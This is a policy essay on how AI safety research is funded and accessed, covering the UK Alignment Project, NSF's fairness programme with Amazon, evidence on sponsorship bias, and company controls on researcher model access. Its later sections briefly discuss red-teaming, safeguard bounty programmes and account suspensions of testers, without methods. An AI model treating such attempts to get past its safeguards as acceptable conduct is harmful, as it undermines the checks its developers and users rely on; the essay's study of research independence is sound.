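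Funders can also shape a programme by influencing what it studies. OpenAI had no part in writing the first call, but it described in its announcement what it thinks outsiders should study. It considers frontier developers best placed to do work that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing, and independent teams best placed to work on theory and ideas that do not fit a company's plans. This reasonably describes what each group can do today, but using it as a rule for choosing projects would leave companies to examine their newest models themselves.

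### The advisory board

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology names seven members of the Alignment Project's advisory board, several of whom have ties to AI companies or to groups that seek grants:

- Sydney Levine is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which is a frontier developer but not one of the fund's listed backers.
- Zico Kolter, listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024.
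- Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, one of the fund's main subjects.
- Yoshua Bengio, listed as a professor in Montreal, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants.

LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker is trained to have as little tendency to act on its own as possible. The project may well have deserved its grant, but Bengio's position would be a conflict of interest (a financial or personal tie that could bias someone's judgement) if the board had any say in the awards.

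It is not clear that the board chose the projects. The department describes it as leading the project, but under the institute's guidance an assessment panel makes recommendations and a selection board makes the decisions. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but did not explain what a person with a conflict would have to do. In a field this small, it would be hard to assemble a board of experts with no ties to applicants or companies. Board members usually handle such conflicts by staying out of decisions that affect them, and the institute could easily publish a list of those who did.

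### The second round that did not open

The government announced the first awards in February 2026, along with a second round for the summer. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI also told researchers to expect applications to reopen then. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

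The change makes it more likely that the first round used up the £27 million. It also hurt people who had planned around the summer call. The institute had invited rejected teams to revise and resubmit their proposals, and a team that kept a researcher on to do this would have paid several months' salary for nothing. The NSF handled this better in 2023, when it published both deadlines at the start and allocated half of the money to each.

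### The NSF's fairness programme with Amazon

In 2019, the NSF opened a programme with Amazon to fund research on fairness in AI, four years before it worked with philanthropists on safety. Fairness is mostly a subject of AI ethics, but the programme is a rare case of a public agency sharing the cost of research with a company that sells the kind of product being studied.

NSF and Amazon each committed $10 million through 2021, according to Government Technology's *Amazon's Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*. The first call offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, and Amazon paid half. Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI* counted 21 projects in the first two years. NSF cut the maximum grant from $1.25 million to $1 million for the final call (NSF 2021). The published award amounts leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice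 for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, so adding them up gives too low a total.

The NSF gave Amazon less access to the selection process than it later gave Open Philanthropy. Under the first call, Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals (NSF, 2019). The company received only summary figures, such as the number of proposals and how reviewers had rated them overall.

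Amazon became much more involved after the teams were selected. It paid its half directly to each winning team under a separate contract or gift agreement. Its researchers could advise teams that agreed to it, and it could take the teams' students as interns. The NSF required each team to send someone to two meetings a year, one of them at Amazon in Seattle. Amazon also received a free, non-exclusive right to use what the teams invented, the same right that the federal government gets.

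Critics objected as soon as the call appeared. Sarah Roberts, an information scholar at UCLA, compared the arrangement to foxes guarding a hen house. Meredith Whittaker complained, in a post quoted by Packt Hub, that Amazon would review applications and advise the winners. Amazon was to advise the winners but not review applications. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* that work on making AI fair must have public funding and peer review, and that society should not rely on industry money to fill the gap. According to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019), the NSF replied that Amazon had no role in selection, that results would be open to everyone, and that many other organisations would benefit.

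The reply answers the charge that Amazon could pick winners, but does not really address what happens after they are chosen. Earlier that year, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face recognition system was worse than its rivals' at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin, and Amazon had attacked their methods. A team in the programme that wanted to run a similar test would have had to do so while holding an agreement with Amazon, perhaps with a student working there, and then travel to Amazon's offices to discuss its research. None of the critics produced a case in which this changed a result, and the programme had barely started when they wrote.

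The wording of the call is also a problem, because the NSF expected the funded projects to bring about "broadened acceptance of AI systems". A team that suspected some face recognition products should not be sold would have struggled to meet that expectation, even if Amazon had not been involved.

Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington objected that academics who refuse company money so that they can study companies freely could not use a federal programme made for their own subject. Others at the university were pleased, including Bill Howe, who called the programme "really quite huge" because it was the first expressly about fairness in AI.

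| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | Fairness programme with Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money | $5m from Open Philanthropy | £5.6m from OpenAI, other shares not stated | $10m from Amazon |
| Who could apply | US universities and non-profits | Universities, non-profits and companies anywhere | US universities and non-profits |
| Size of grant | Up to $1.5m | Usually £50,000 to £1m | $600,000 to $1.25m |
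| Did private funders see proposals? | Yes | Allowed to review and score them | No |
| Who made the awards? | NSF | Selection board, with funders allowed their own criteria | NSF |
| Private funders' staff | Barred from proposals | No published bar | Could advise winning teams |

None of the three programmes had the strictest rule in every row. A programme that combined the NSF's ban on donors' staff with its ban on Amazon seeing proposals would have a stronger firewall than any of the three, though even that might not be enough.

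### Nationality and legal status

Public funders often require applicants to be in their own country, as the NSF does, because taxpayers expect to support their own universities. In AI safety, this rule excludes researchers abroad even though a method for detecting deception in a model is just as useful to Americans if someone in Toronto discovers it. The Alignment Project accepted applicants from other countries, and researchers in eight countries won grants.

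Open rules do not spread funding evenly across countries. Applications came from 42 countries, and at least 34 of those had no successful applications. Many of the 34 probably sent only one or two, and with a success rate of 7.5%, it would not be surprising if all of those failed. The institute would have to publish the number of applications from each country to show whether other factors contributed.

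Legal status is a bigger obstacle for individuals. The Alignment Project requires lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students can join a project but cannot lead one. The institute welcomed independent researchers and offered to help match them with a host, case by case. They could not use the grant to set up their own organisation, because UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes the cost of registering a new company or charity. A public body can fund researchers without a host organisation, as ARIA does for two researchers who have no institution in its Safeguarded AI programme.

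Under British subsidy law, a company that has received more than £315,000 of certain public grants in three years may be ineligible for an Alignment Project grant. The law exists to stop governments from giving some firms an unfair advantage. The limit matters little to a company as large as Microsoft, but it could easily exclude a 10-person company that tests AI models and has already won one or two British grants. The rule can also apply to non-profits that sell services.

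### Security and financial checks

The Alignment Project's checks are mainly financial. The institute verifies that an organisation is legally registered, reviews its finances, and screens for fraud and money laundering. It can ask for more, but its published guidance does not describe security vetting of individual researchers.

Financial checks and payment in arrears favour old and wealthy institutions. A university with large reserves passes the checks easily and can wait for its money, but a new non-profit has few years of accounts and little in the bank. The AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, so a group that spends £40,000 a month must find at least the first £40,000 itself. The institute may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases, but the group must still pass the financial check.

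### Overheads

Overheads, or indirect costs, are expenses such as buildings, heating and accounting that support research without belonging to one project. Funders treat them very differently:

| Funder or programme | Overheads allowed |
|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences | At most 10% of the grant |
| Alignment Project | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated sum that the institute must accept |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | No special limit |
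| ARIA | Allowed if calculated by an accepted method |

The overhead cap in Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) leaves at least $900,000 of a $1 million grant for the research itself. This is more attractive to the researcher than to the university. If a university spends 50 cents on overheads for every dollar of research, it needs $450,000 to support a $900,000 project. Schmidt Sciences would cover $100,000, and the university would have to find the other $350,000 from fees, endowment or other grants. A rich university can do that for a project it wants, but a poorer one may tell its staff not to apply, even though the eligibility rules don't exclude them.

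The Alignment Project's 20% option falls in between. A project with £300,000 of salaries and £100,000 of other costs could claim £60,000, or 13% of the total. Universities that need more can submit their own calculation, but the institute warned that it would have to review the figures, which would take much longer than processing the 20% option.

Rules on co-funding can also favour richer applicants. The NSF did not let universities volunteer their own money in either programme, so they could not compete on how much they added. ARIA promised in its *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines* to cover all of a project's costs, but it still welcomed contributions. Applicants with nothing to contribute may reasonably wonder whether this counts against them.

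### Company employees and shareholders

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was the strictest of these programmes about company staff. Companies could not apply, and the donors' employees could not help applicants. The Alignment Project let companies apply and published no rule against its funders' employees taking part. Under its published rules, an Anthropic researcher could have collaborated on a proposal to the fund, which Anthropic supports, subject to the institute's decisions on conflicts of interest.

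None of the three programmes' published eligibility rules mentions share ownership. A researcher who left Anthropic for a university may hold shares worth more than a lifetime's salary, and could apply for public money to test whether the company's models are safe. Universities often have conflict-of-interest rules, but these vary, and a small non-profit may have none.

The question of industry ties also applies to the funder. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts it assigns to proposals judge the first stage and help shape the full applications. Former company staff may be the best people for this, since few others know how frontier models are built. But applicants would have more reason to trust the process if they knew whether these experts still held shares in their former employers.

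A complete ban on shareholders would probably do more harm than good, because it would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience. Disclosure would do much less harm. A funder could require applicants and reviewers to declare any holding in an AI company, and keep them away from studies of that company if the holding is large.

### Who is left out in practice

Some researchers can meet every formal rule and still have little chance of funding. The Alignment Project did not bar newcomers, but it asked for applicants' five most relevant previous outputs and warned career changers that approval was unlikely without evidence of successful work in the field. Someone with ten years' experience in aviation safety and no AI publications could therefore struggle, even though the fund wanted ideas from other disciplines. However, one of the four projects that CIFAR chose is led by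 a physicist, who will use simulated data from high-energy physics to study how AI models learn.

Funders can also exclude applicants because of the subject of their research. Schmidt Sciences does not fund research that aims to promote a particular policy or law. The Alignment Project accepted work on governance but did not allow grants to pay for lobbying. A legal scholar could use a grant from the project to study who should be liable when an AI agent causes damage, but not to campaign for a particular liability rule. These limits are reasonable for public money and for many charities, but groups that combine research with campaigning have to keep separate accounts or look for funding elsewhere.

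Weber's objection to the Amazon programme also applies to the Alignment Project. A researcher who wants to stay independent of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon could apply, but the guidance described no way to accept the government's money and decline the companies' money. OpenAI joined the funders after applications closed, so applicants could not have known that its money might pay for their work.

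## Does money from a company change what researchers find?

Keeping companies out of project selection matters only if their money would otherwise change the research. Medical researchers have tested this for decades by looking for a funding effect, a tendency for sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. They have found one in drug trials and a far larger one in reviews of the harm from tobacco smoke. Studies of technology companies have mostly counted researchers' ties to them, which cannot show whether those ties changed the researchers' conclusions.

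### How funding can shape research without fraud

A company can influence a field before anyone collects data, by paying for research on some questions and not others. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds extensive research on the link between obesity and a lack of exercise. These studies may be sound and useful, but if they far outnumber studies of sugar, a politician who reads all the research could still get the wrong idea of what causes obesity. The essay argues that technology companies have similarly supported studies of how to stop users from sharing false news, which draw attention away from how platforms spread it.

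The design of a study can also favour one answer. Meta researchers who looked for benefits to users' well-being counted a result as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform, but classed the difference as not significant, though it would have been significant under the looser standard. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and the teams may have had sound reasons for their choices. But if researchers demand stronger evidence for harms than for benefits, the product will look better than it is.

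Experiments in which people give up social media for a few weeks can also miss harm that builds up over years, because that harm may not go away in a month. A two-week trial of a chatbot could likewise miss a dependence that takes a year to form.

Companies also decide which of their own results to publish. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children who use its virtual reality products. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

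A company can mislead readers even if it never hides a harm. If it tests ten safety features that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a success. If the company publishes only that result, readers will wrongly conclude that the feature works, even though the experiment was reported honestly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, so they suspect that this happened when Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had reduced hate speech. Their suspicion is plausible, but nobody outside the company can check it.

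Finally, company money can change a field's findings by advancing some researchers' careers over others. A company can fund researchers whose existing methods tend to produce results it likes, without interfering in their work. Philosophers of science call this industrial selection. In a hypothetical field, 100 research groups each publish one study a year on whether chatbots harm their users. Half use a method that finds harm in 60% of studies, and half use one that finds it in 20%, so 40% of all the studies report harm. If a company funds only the groups using the second method and they double their output, the share of studies that report harm falls to 33%, although no researcher has changed a method or a conclusion.

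The effect of company funding can grow over time, because researchers with more money publish more, train more students and become editors. Drug companies once funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field.

### Reviews of passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. They recorded whether each review concluded that passive smoking was harmful, rated its quality, and noted whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry. Reviews make a good test because they draw on much the same published studies, so differences in their conclusions are less likely to come from different data.

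*Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, by Bero, reports that a tie to the industry was the only factor associated with a conclusion of no harm. The odds ratio was very large, at 88.4, but Bero mistakenly treats it as a ratio of probabilities when she writes "about 90 times more likely". Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If 10% of the reviews by authors without industry ties had found no harm, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives nearly 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%, so authors with ties would be about nine times as likely to find no harm.

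The estimate is also imprecise because the study covered only 106 articles. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 16.4 to 476.5. Even at the bottom of that range, the probability in the example would rise from 10% to 65%. The interval for article quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study shows almost nothing about whether quality mattered.

Tobacco companies or their affiliates also sponsored six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. None of the 11 used peer review. Of the symposium articles, 46% agreed with the industry's position that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of a sample of journal articles.

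Lawsuits later forced the tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which reveal much more about the causes of this pattern than a statistical comparison could. Lawyers and executives had chosen many of the projects. The companies' Center for Indoor Air Research spent $11.2 million on peer-reviewed projects between 1989 and 1993, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives selected another $4 million worth of projects themselves. Almost two-thirds of these studied second-hand smoke, but most measured how much of it people breathed in rather than how it affected their health.

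A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study that the centre funded. The tobacco case shows how far an industry can go when it secretly controls research, but the odds ratio of 88.4 is a poor guide to what would happen in an open grant programme with some company money.

### Drug and device trials

Ordinary sponsorship is easier to study in medicine. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and that trials of one type of drug are often similar enough to compare. In the 2017 edition of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers that made such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials.

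| Sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Found favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |
| Reached a favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Drew conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 | Not given |

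A risk ratio compares probabilities directly, and "risk" here means the chance of an outcome. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials did. This effect is much smaller than the one in the tobacco reviews, but it could easily change which drugs doctors prescribe.

When an outcome is common, an odds ratio makes a difference look larger than a risk ratio does. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena and colleagues, 2023) found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded jointly by industry and others. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is 1.15. All of these trials had some industry money, so the comparison doesn't show how trials without it would differ.

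The table's row on harms is probably the most relevant to AI safety, but it has the weakest evidence. The estimate comes from four papers, and its interval is so wide that sponsored trials could be either much more or much less likely to report favourable results on harms. The drug evidence that funding affects findings is therefore much stronger for whether products work than for whether they are safe.

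Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment. A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor if, for example, it compares a new drug with too low a dose of an old one. A reviewer who checks only whether a team followed its methods would miss this.

### Does the money change results, or follow them?

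Cochrane concludes that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but this kind of comparison cannot prove that it causes them, because sponsors are not assigned to trials at random. A company would rather pay for a trial of a promising drug than a doubtful one, while a public funder may deliberately test a treatment that many doctors distrust. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the drugs tested.

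The difference could also come from which researchers the company chooses to fund. In the example of the 100 groups, the company picked groups that already tended to find less harm, so funded studies find harm 20% of the time and unfunded ones 60%. A statistician who saw only those two numbers might wrongly conclude that the money had changed the results.

Selection can't easily explain the last row of the table, because that row compares each study's conclusions with its own results. If the two agreed in 80 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 66 of every 100 sponsored ones. If companies funded studies of better drugs, both the results and the conclusions should be more favorable, but there is no obvious reason the two would disagree more often. This is some of the best evidence that sponsorship affects how researchers write up their work, although it rests on six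 papers and the interval nearly reaches 1.

If companies only choose which researchers to fund, without changing what they find, an individual professor's work deserves as much trust after a grant as before. The difference between selection and influence matters less to a government that relies on the whole literature, because selection alone can make a product look safer than it is.

### Counting ties to technology companies

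*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined how large technology companies fund academics and compared those companies to tobacco companies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites a finding, apparently from that work, that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The figure shows that such ties were common among people who wrote about AI's effects on society before ChatGPT appeared, but not whether those authors wrote more favorably about the companies.

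*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* is an argument supported by examples, with little measurement of its own. It reports that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its awards or fellowships, while a large database lists only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledge the company's money. This suggests that many recipients don't disclose their funding, but the first number counts people and the second counts publications, and a recipient may publish many papers or none.

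A later study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked whether 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals disclosed their authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. It searched public records and counted a tie if an author had received a company's money, worked for it or published with its employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. By this measure, 49% of the papers had a tie, but a reader could have found one in only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

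These ties can be slight. A paper about Facebook counts if one of its authors had recently published with a Google employee, and past collaboration was the most common type of tie. Only 21% of authors had any tie, but most papers have several authors, and one with a tie is enough for the paper to count. But the study probably undercounted funded authors, because the public records missed a lot of company funding. For journal editors, whose CVs the team could also check, those records showed only 14% of the known years of company funding.

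The top 10% of authors had 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Editors with recent company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those ties appeared in the published papers. This pattern is consistent with companies shaping careers, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may instead seek out people who are already prominent.

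The paper also estimates that about 80% of the articles had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This figure is much less certain, because it depends on anonymous reviewers resembling the 82 who let journals print their names. It would be wrong to dismiss all of those articles, since a reviewer who once worked with Microsoft may have been fair. Two of the paper's four authors disclose that they belong to a university centre that has received money and cloud credits from Microsoft.

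The study's closest test of a funding effect is its comparison of topics. Company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms themselves behave. This fits the idea that companies prefer studies of users to studies of their products, but the data don't show whether companies redirected researchers or supported people who already wanted to study users. The team did not classify the papers' conclusions, so the study also cannot show whether researchers with ties were less critical of the companies.

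Gnewuch and Ruas collected about 49,800 AI papers from 10 leading conferences between 1998 and 2022 and used the acknowledgements to identify who funded each one. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funders and 10 for papers that named no funder.

Company money may not have caused the extra citations. Companies hire and fund researchers who are already established, and they produce software that thousands of papers cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. The type of funding also explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, or about 2%.

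Citation counts measure how much attention a paper received, not whether it favoured its sponsor. Attention still matters because any bias in company-funded work would reach more people. Papers about social media that had company ties also had about twice the impact of the others, and policy documents referred to them more often.

### How far do the comparisons hold?

None of these studies tests whether company-funded AI safety research reaches conclusions more favorable to the company, so the case for a funding effect there rests on analogy. The analogy is closest for evaluations of products. A team that tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is in much the same position as one that looks for a drug's side effects, because in both cases a bad result could lead customers to leave or regulators to write new rules.

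Much AI safety research tries to develop safety methods. Suppose a developer pays a university group to build a tool that detects when a model is lying. The developer plans to use the tool, so it has little reason to want a false report that the tool works. This differs from tobacco research and makes a strong bias in the results less likely.

But this difference may disappear once the developer tells its customers and regulators that the lie detector makes its model safe, because a study of how well the detector works is then a test of a product. Most drug trials also test whether something works, and Cochrane found its best evidence of a funding effect in those trials. A company-funded study of a new idea therefore deserves more trust than one of a safeguard the company already advertises.

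Money can also influence which topics method research covers. A company could fund excellent work on what happens inside its models and none on whether it should release them. Every result might be correct, but the field would still learn much more about the first question than the second. Chesterman and Loy's evidence that corporate research favours work done before release fits this pattern, though companies may also choose those topics because they know most about them.

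AI developers may also have more reason than tobacco companies to look for faults. A developer that finds its model easy to trick can often retrain it and sell a better version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies are most likely to hide a finding when they can't fix the problem without becoming unprofitable, as happened with asbestos. In AI, that would apply more to harms that come from a product's appeal, such as people finding it hard to stop talking to a chatbot, than to ordinary technical faults.

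It is also less clear which findings favour an AI company. A drug maker wants its drug to look safe and effective. A frontier developer may lose customers if a study shows that its model can help hackers, but the same study could convince investors that the model is powerful, or support safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Company funding could therefore make some conclusions more alarming and others more reassuring, and an average across both might show no effect.

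Foundations can have a similar influence, because industrial selection requires only a funder with a preference. They don't profit from the results, which removes one reason for bias. But Bero notes that some interest groups are not businesses, and that public health groups tend to emphasise harm. Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant private funder, gives because it thinks the risks are serious. If it prefers researchers who agree, the effect in the example of the 100 groups will run in the opposite direction, and the literature will contain more warnings than it otherwise would.

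### What a direct test would involve

Researchers could test this directly by collecting studies that judge a named company's model or safeguard. Two readers who had not been told who wrote or funded each study would rate its verdict as favourable or unfavourable to the company. The researchers would then compare studies funded by that company with studies funded by its rivals, foundations and governments. Besides cash, they would have to record free credits, access to models, past jobs at AI companies and shares in them. They should also compare studies of the same model wherever possible, since companies might fund more research on newer models that really are safer.

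The test would need around 210 studies in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in drug trials, with favourable results rising from 50% to about 64%. *Whose Safety?* counted 1,282 safety papers in 2025, but only some of those evaluate a particular company's product, and fewer still will have been funded by that company. The test would therefore probably need several years of papers. Undisclosed funding would also make any effect look smaller, because some sponsored studies would be counted as independent.

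This design would still leave the question of selection open. A pooled fund could answer part of it by first choosing the winning projects, then deciding at random which of them to pay with company money and telling the researchers who funds them. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, would come from the money, because no company would have chosen its own recipients. But with 60 projects, as in the Alignment Project's first round, the fund could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in favourable verdicts from 50% to about 82%. Many of the projects would also reach no verdict on a company, because they would be developing methods.

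A cheaper experiment would give about 420 researchers the same records of conversations between a chatbot and its users. The chatbot's developer would pay a randomly chosen half of the researchers, and a public body would pay the rest. Each researcher would decide what counts as a harmful answer, analyse the records and write a conclusion. Since everyone would have the same data, a clear difference between the two groups would show that the source of the money had affected their judgement. The experiment would probably understate the effect of a long relationship with a company, because few people's careers depend on who pays for a single week's work.

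## Can researchers be independent when companies control the models and the computers?

A researcher who takes no money from AI companies may still depend on them for access to the systems under study. A model's developer can decide who uses it, how much of its workings they see and which experiments they may run. These decisions can limit a study's questions and methods as much as a grant's conditions can.

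### What a study needs besides money

The simplest kind of access is asking a model questions, usually through an API, which lets a researcher's program send thousands of queries and store the answers. Queries are enough to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but they reveal little about why. To find out, researchers need the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. With the weights, a team can follow the calculations behind an answer, or change some of those calculations and see whether the answer changes.

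Other studies need data that usually only the developer holds. Researchers have to search a model's training data to find where it picked up a bias, and they need months of usage records to learn whether lonely people come to rely on a chatbot. Nearly every study also needs computing time, and studies that involve training a model need more of it.

| What the study needs | Example of a question | Can an openly released model replace it? |
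|---|---|---|
| Queries | How often does this chatbot give dangerous advice? | Only for questions about models in general |
| Weights | What happens inside a model when it gives a false answer? | Yes, for developing methods |
| Training data | Which documents taught the model a bias? | Only if the developer released the data too |
| Usage records | Do heavy users become dependent? | No |
| Computing time | Does a safety method still work on larger models? | No, running an open model adds to the need |

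*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that outside testers concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Llama was popular because researchers could download it and run it on their own computers, without an account that Meta could close. OpenAI's models were popular partly because so many people used them.

Researchers can do much of the work on new safety methods with open models, but they can't use them to determine whether a particular company's product is safe. A commercial chatbot combines a model with other software, so when it refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the question, or the website cut off the answer. Companies also update and withdraw their models, so another team may be unable to repeat a study six months later. Downloaded weights don't change,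 but their licence can carry conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's right to the model if they used its output in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

### What the access programmes offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both give outside researchers free API credits, normally worth no more than $1,000. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not reply to applicants it rejects. It supports the safety and alignment topics it considers high priority. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and accepts a wider range of subjects, including fairness and AI's effects on society. It is especially interested in researchers with little money.

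A thousand dollars in credits covers many short conversations but far fewer runs of AI agents, which may work for hours on one task. If each run costs $20, the credits pay for 50 runs, and a dangerous failure that happens once in 100 runs has about a 60% chance of never appearing. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of hacking ability, where models do better the more computing the evaluator can afford. A poorly funded evaluator will therefore tend to underestimate a system's abilities.

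Neither programme covers unreleased models. Anthropic reserves these for a small number of testing partners. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists Britain's AISI, the American CAISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, among the organisations that have evaluated its models. OpenAI also invites outsiders to test its systems, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the confidentiality and publication terms. Invited testers may see a model early enough to influence its release, but the company chooses who they are.

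The free credits do not exempt researchers from the companies' ordinary rules. This matters most for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions to test its safeguards looks much like someone who wants to make a bomb. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn users, slow their access or close their accounts, according to its *Usage Policy*.

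There are ways around this, but the company controls them. Anthropic runs a bounty programme for people who find ways past its safeguards, and it can adjust the safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It may also exempt researchers who already work closely with one of its employees, if that employee requests it. Researchers whose work has embarrassed Anthropic may find it hard to get such a sponsor. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they think it has suspended them by mistake.

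OpenAI's rules on publication are looser than its rules on use. Under its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about its models' weaknesses and does not require researchers to get approval before they publish, though it asks them to report safety and security problems immediately. An outsider who pays for queries and follows the usage rules can therefore do independent research, but only on questions that can be answered by querying the models.

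### Suspended accounts and the safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. One co-author, the artist Reid Southen, tested whether Midjourney copied existing images. The company repeatedly suspended him without warning, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

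It is hard to say how common this was, because the paper relies on informal discussions among researchers and withholds most of the details to protect them. It also notes that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But such a sample would miss people who never began a study because they feared losing their accounts. Some of those who went ahead chose milder tests or shared their findings only with close colleagues.

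Researchers also worried about lawsuits. In the United States, a company can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking, or under a section of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. Researchers would have to protect people's privacy, stay away from systems outside the agreed limits and report problems promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, unlike Meta and Anthropic under their policies at the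 time.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers' accounts. Companies would agree not to restrict research on the grounds that it was against their interests, and to restore accounts they had closed unfairly. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. Or companies could set up an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers.

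One objection to protecting researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, and that anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits, where a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards, than for suspensions, where a company has to decide immediately whether to cut off a user who seems to be designing a weapon. Approving researchers in advance would deal with that problem, but it could exclude people without a university affiliation, and a company might agree to work only with friendly institutions. Companies also can't protect researchers from criminal charges, and generating some kinds of images is illegal even in a test.

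### What companies and lawmakers have done since

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the limits remained unclear. OpenAI's appeals route and Anthropic's special programmes also partly overlap with the proposal. But in March 2026 Anthropic still told red-teamers in its credit programme that it would enforce its usage rules against them as normal, which the technical safe harbour was meant to prevent.

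Governments have done more to secure model access for their own testers than for independent ones. The Paris Peace Forum found that some jurisdictions are beginning to require access to advanced models, but mainly for regulators and the evaluators they appoint. In June 2026, a US executive order set up classified testing of frontier models' hacking abilities by the National Security Agency, which shares the findings only as appropriate. Most independent researchers still rely on access that developers can withdraw.

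### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented example of outsiders working with a company's data comes from social media research. In 2020 Meta and a group of academics began a series of studies of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. The small fall in votes for Donald Trump that the researchers classed as not significant was a finding of this project. The project had 17 outside researchers, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*.

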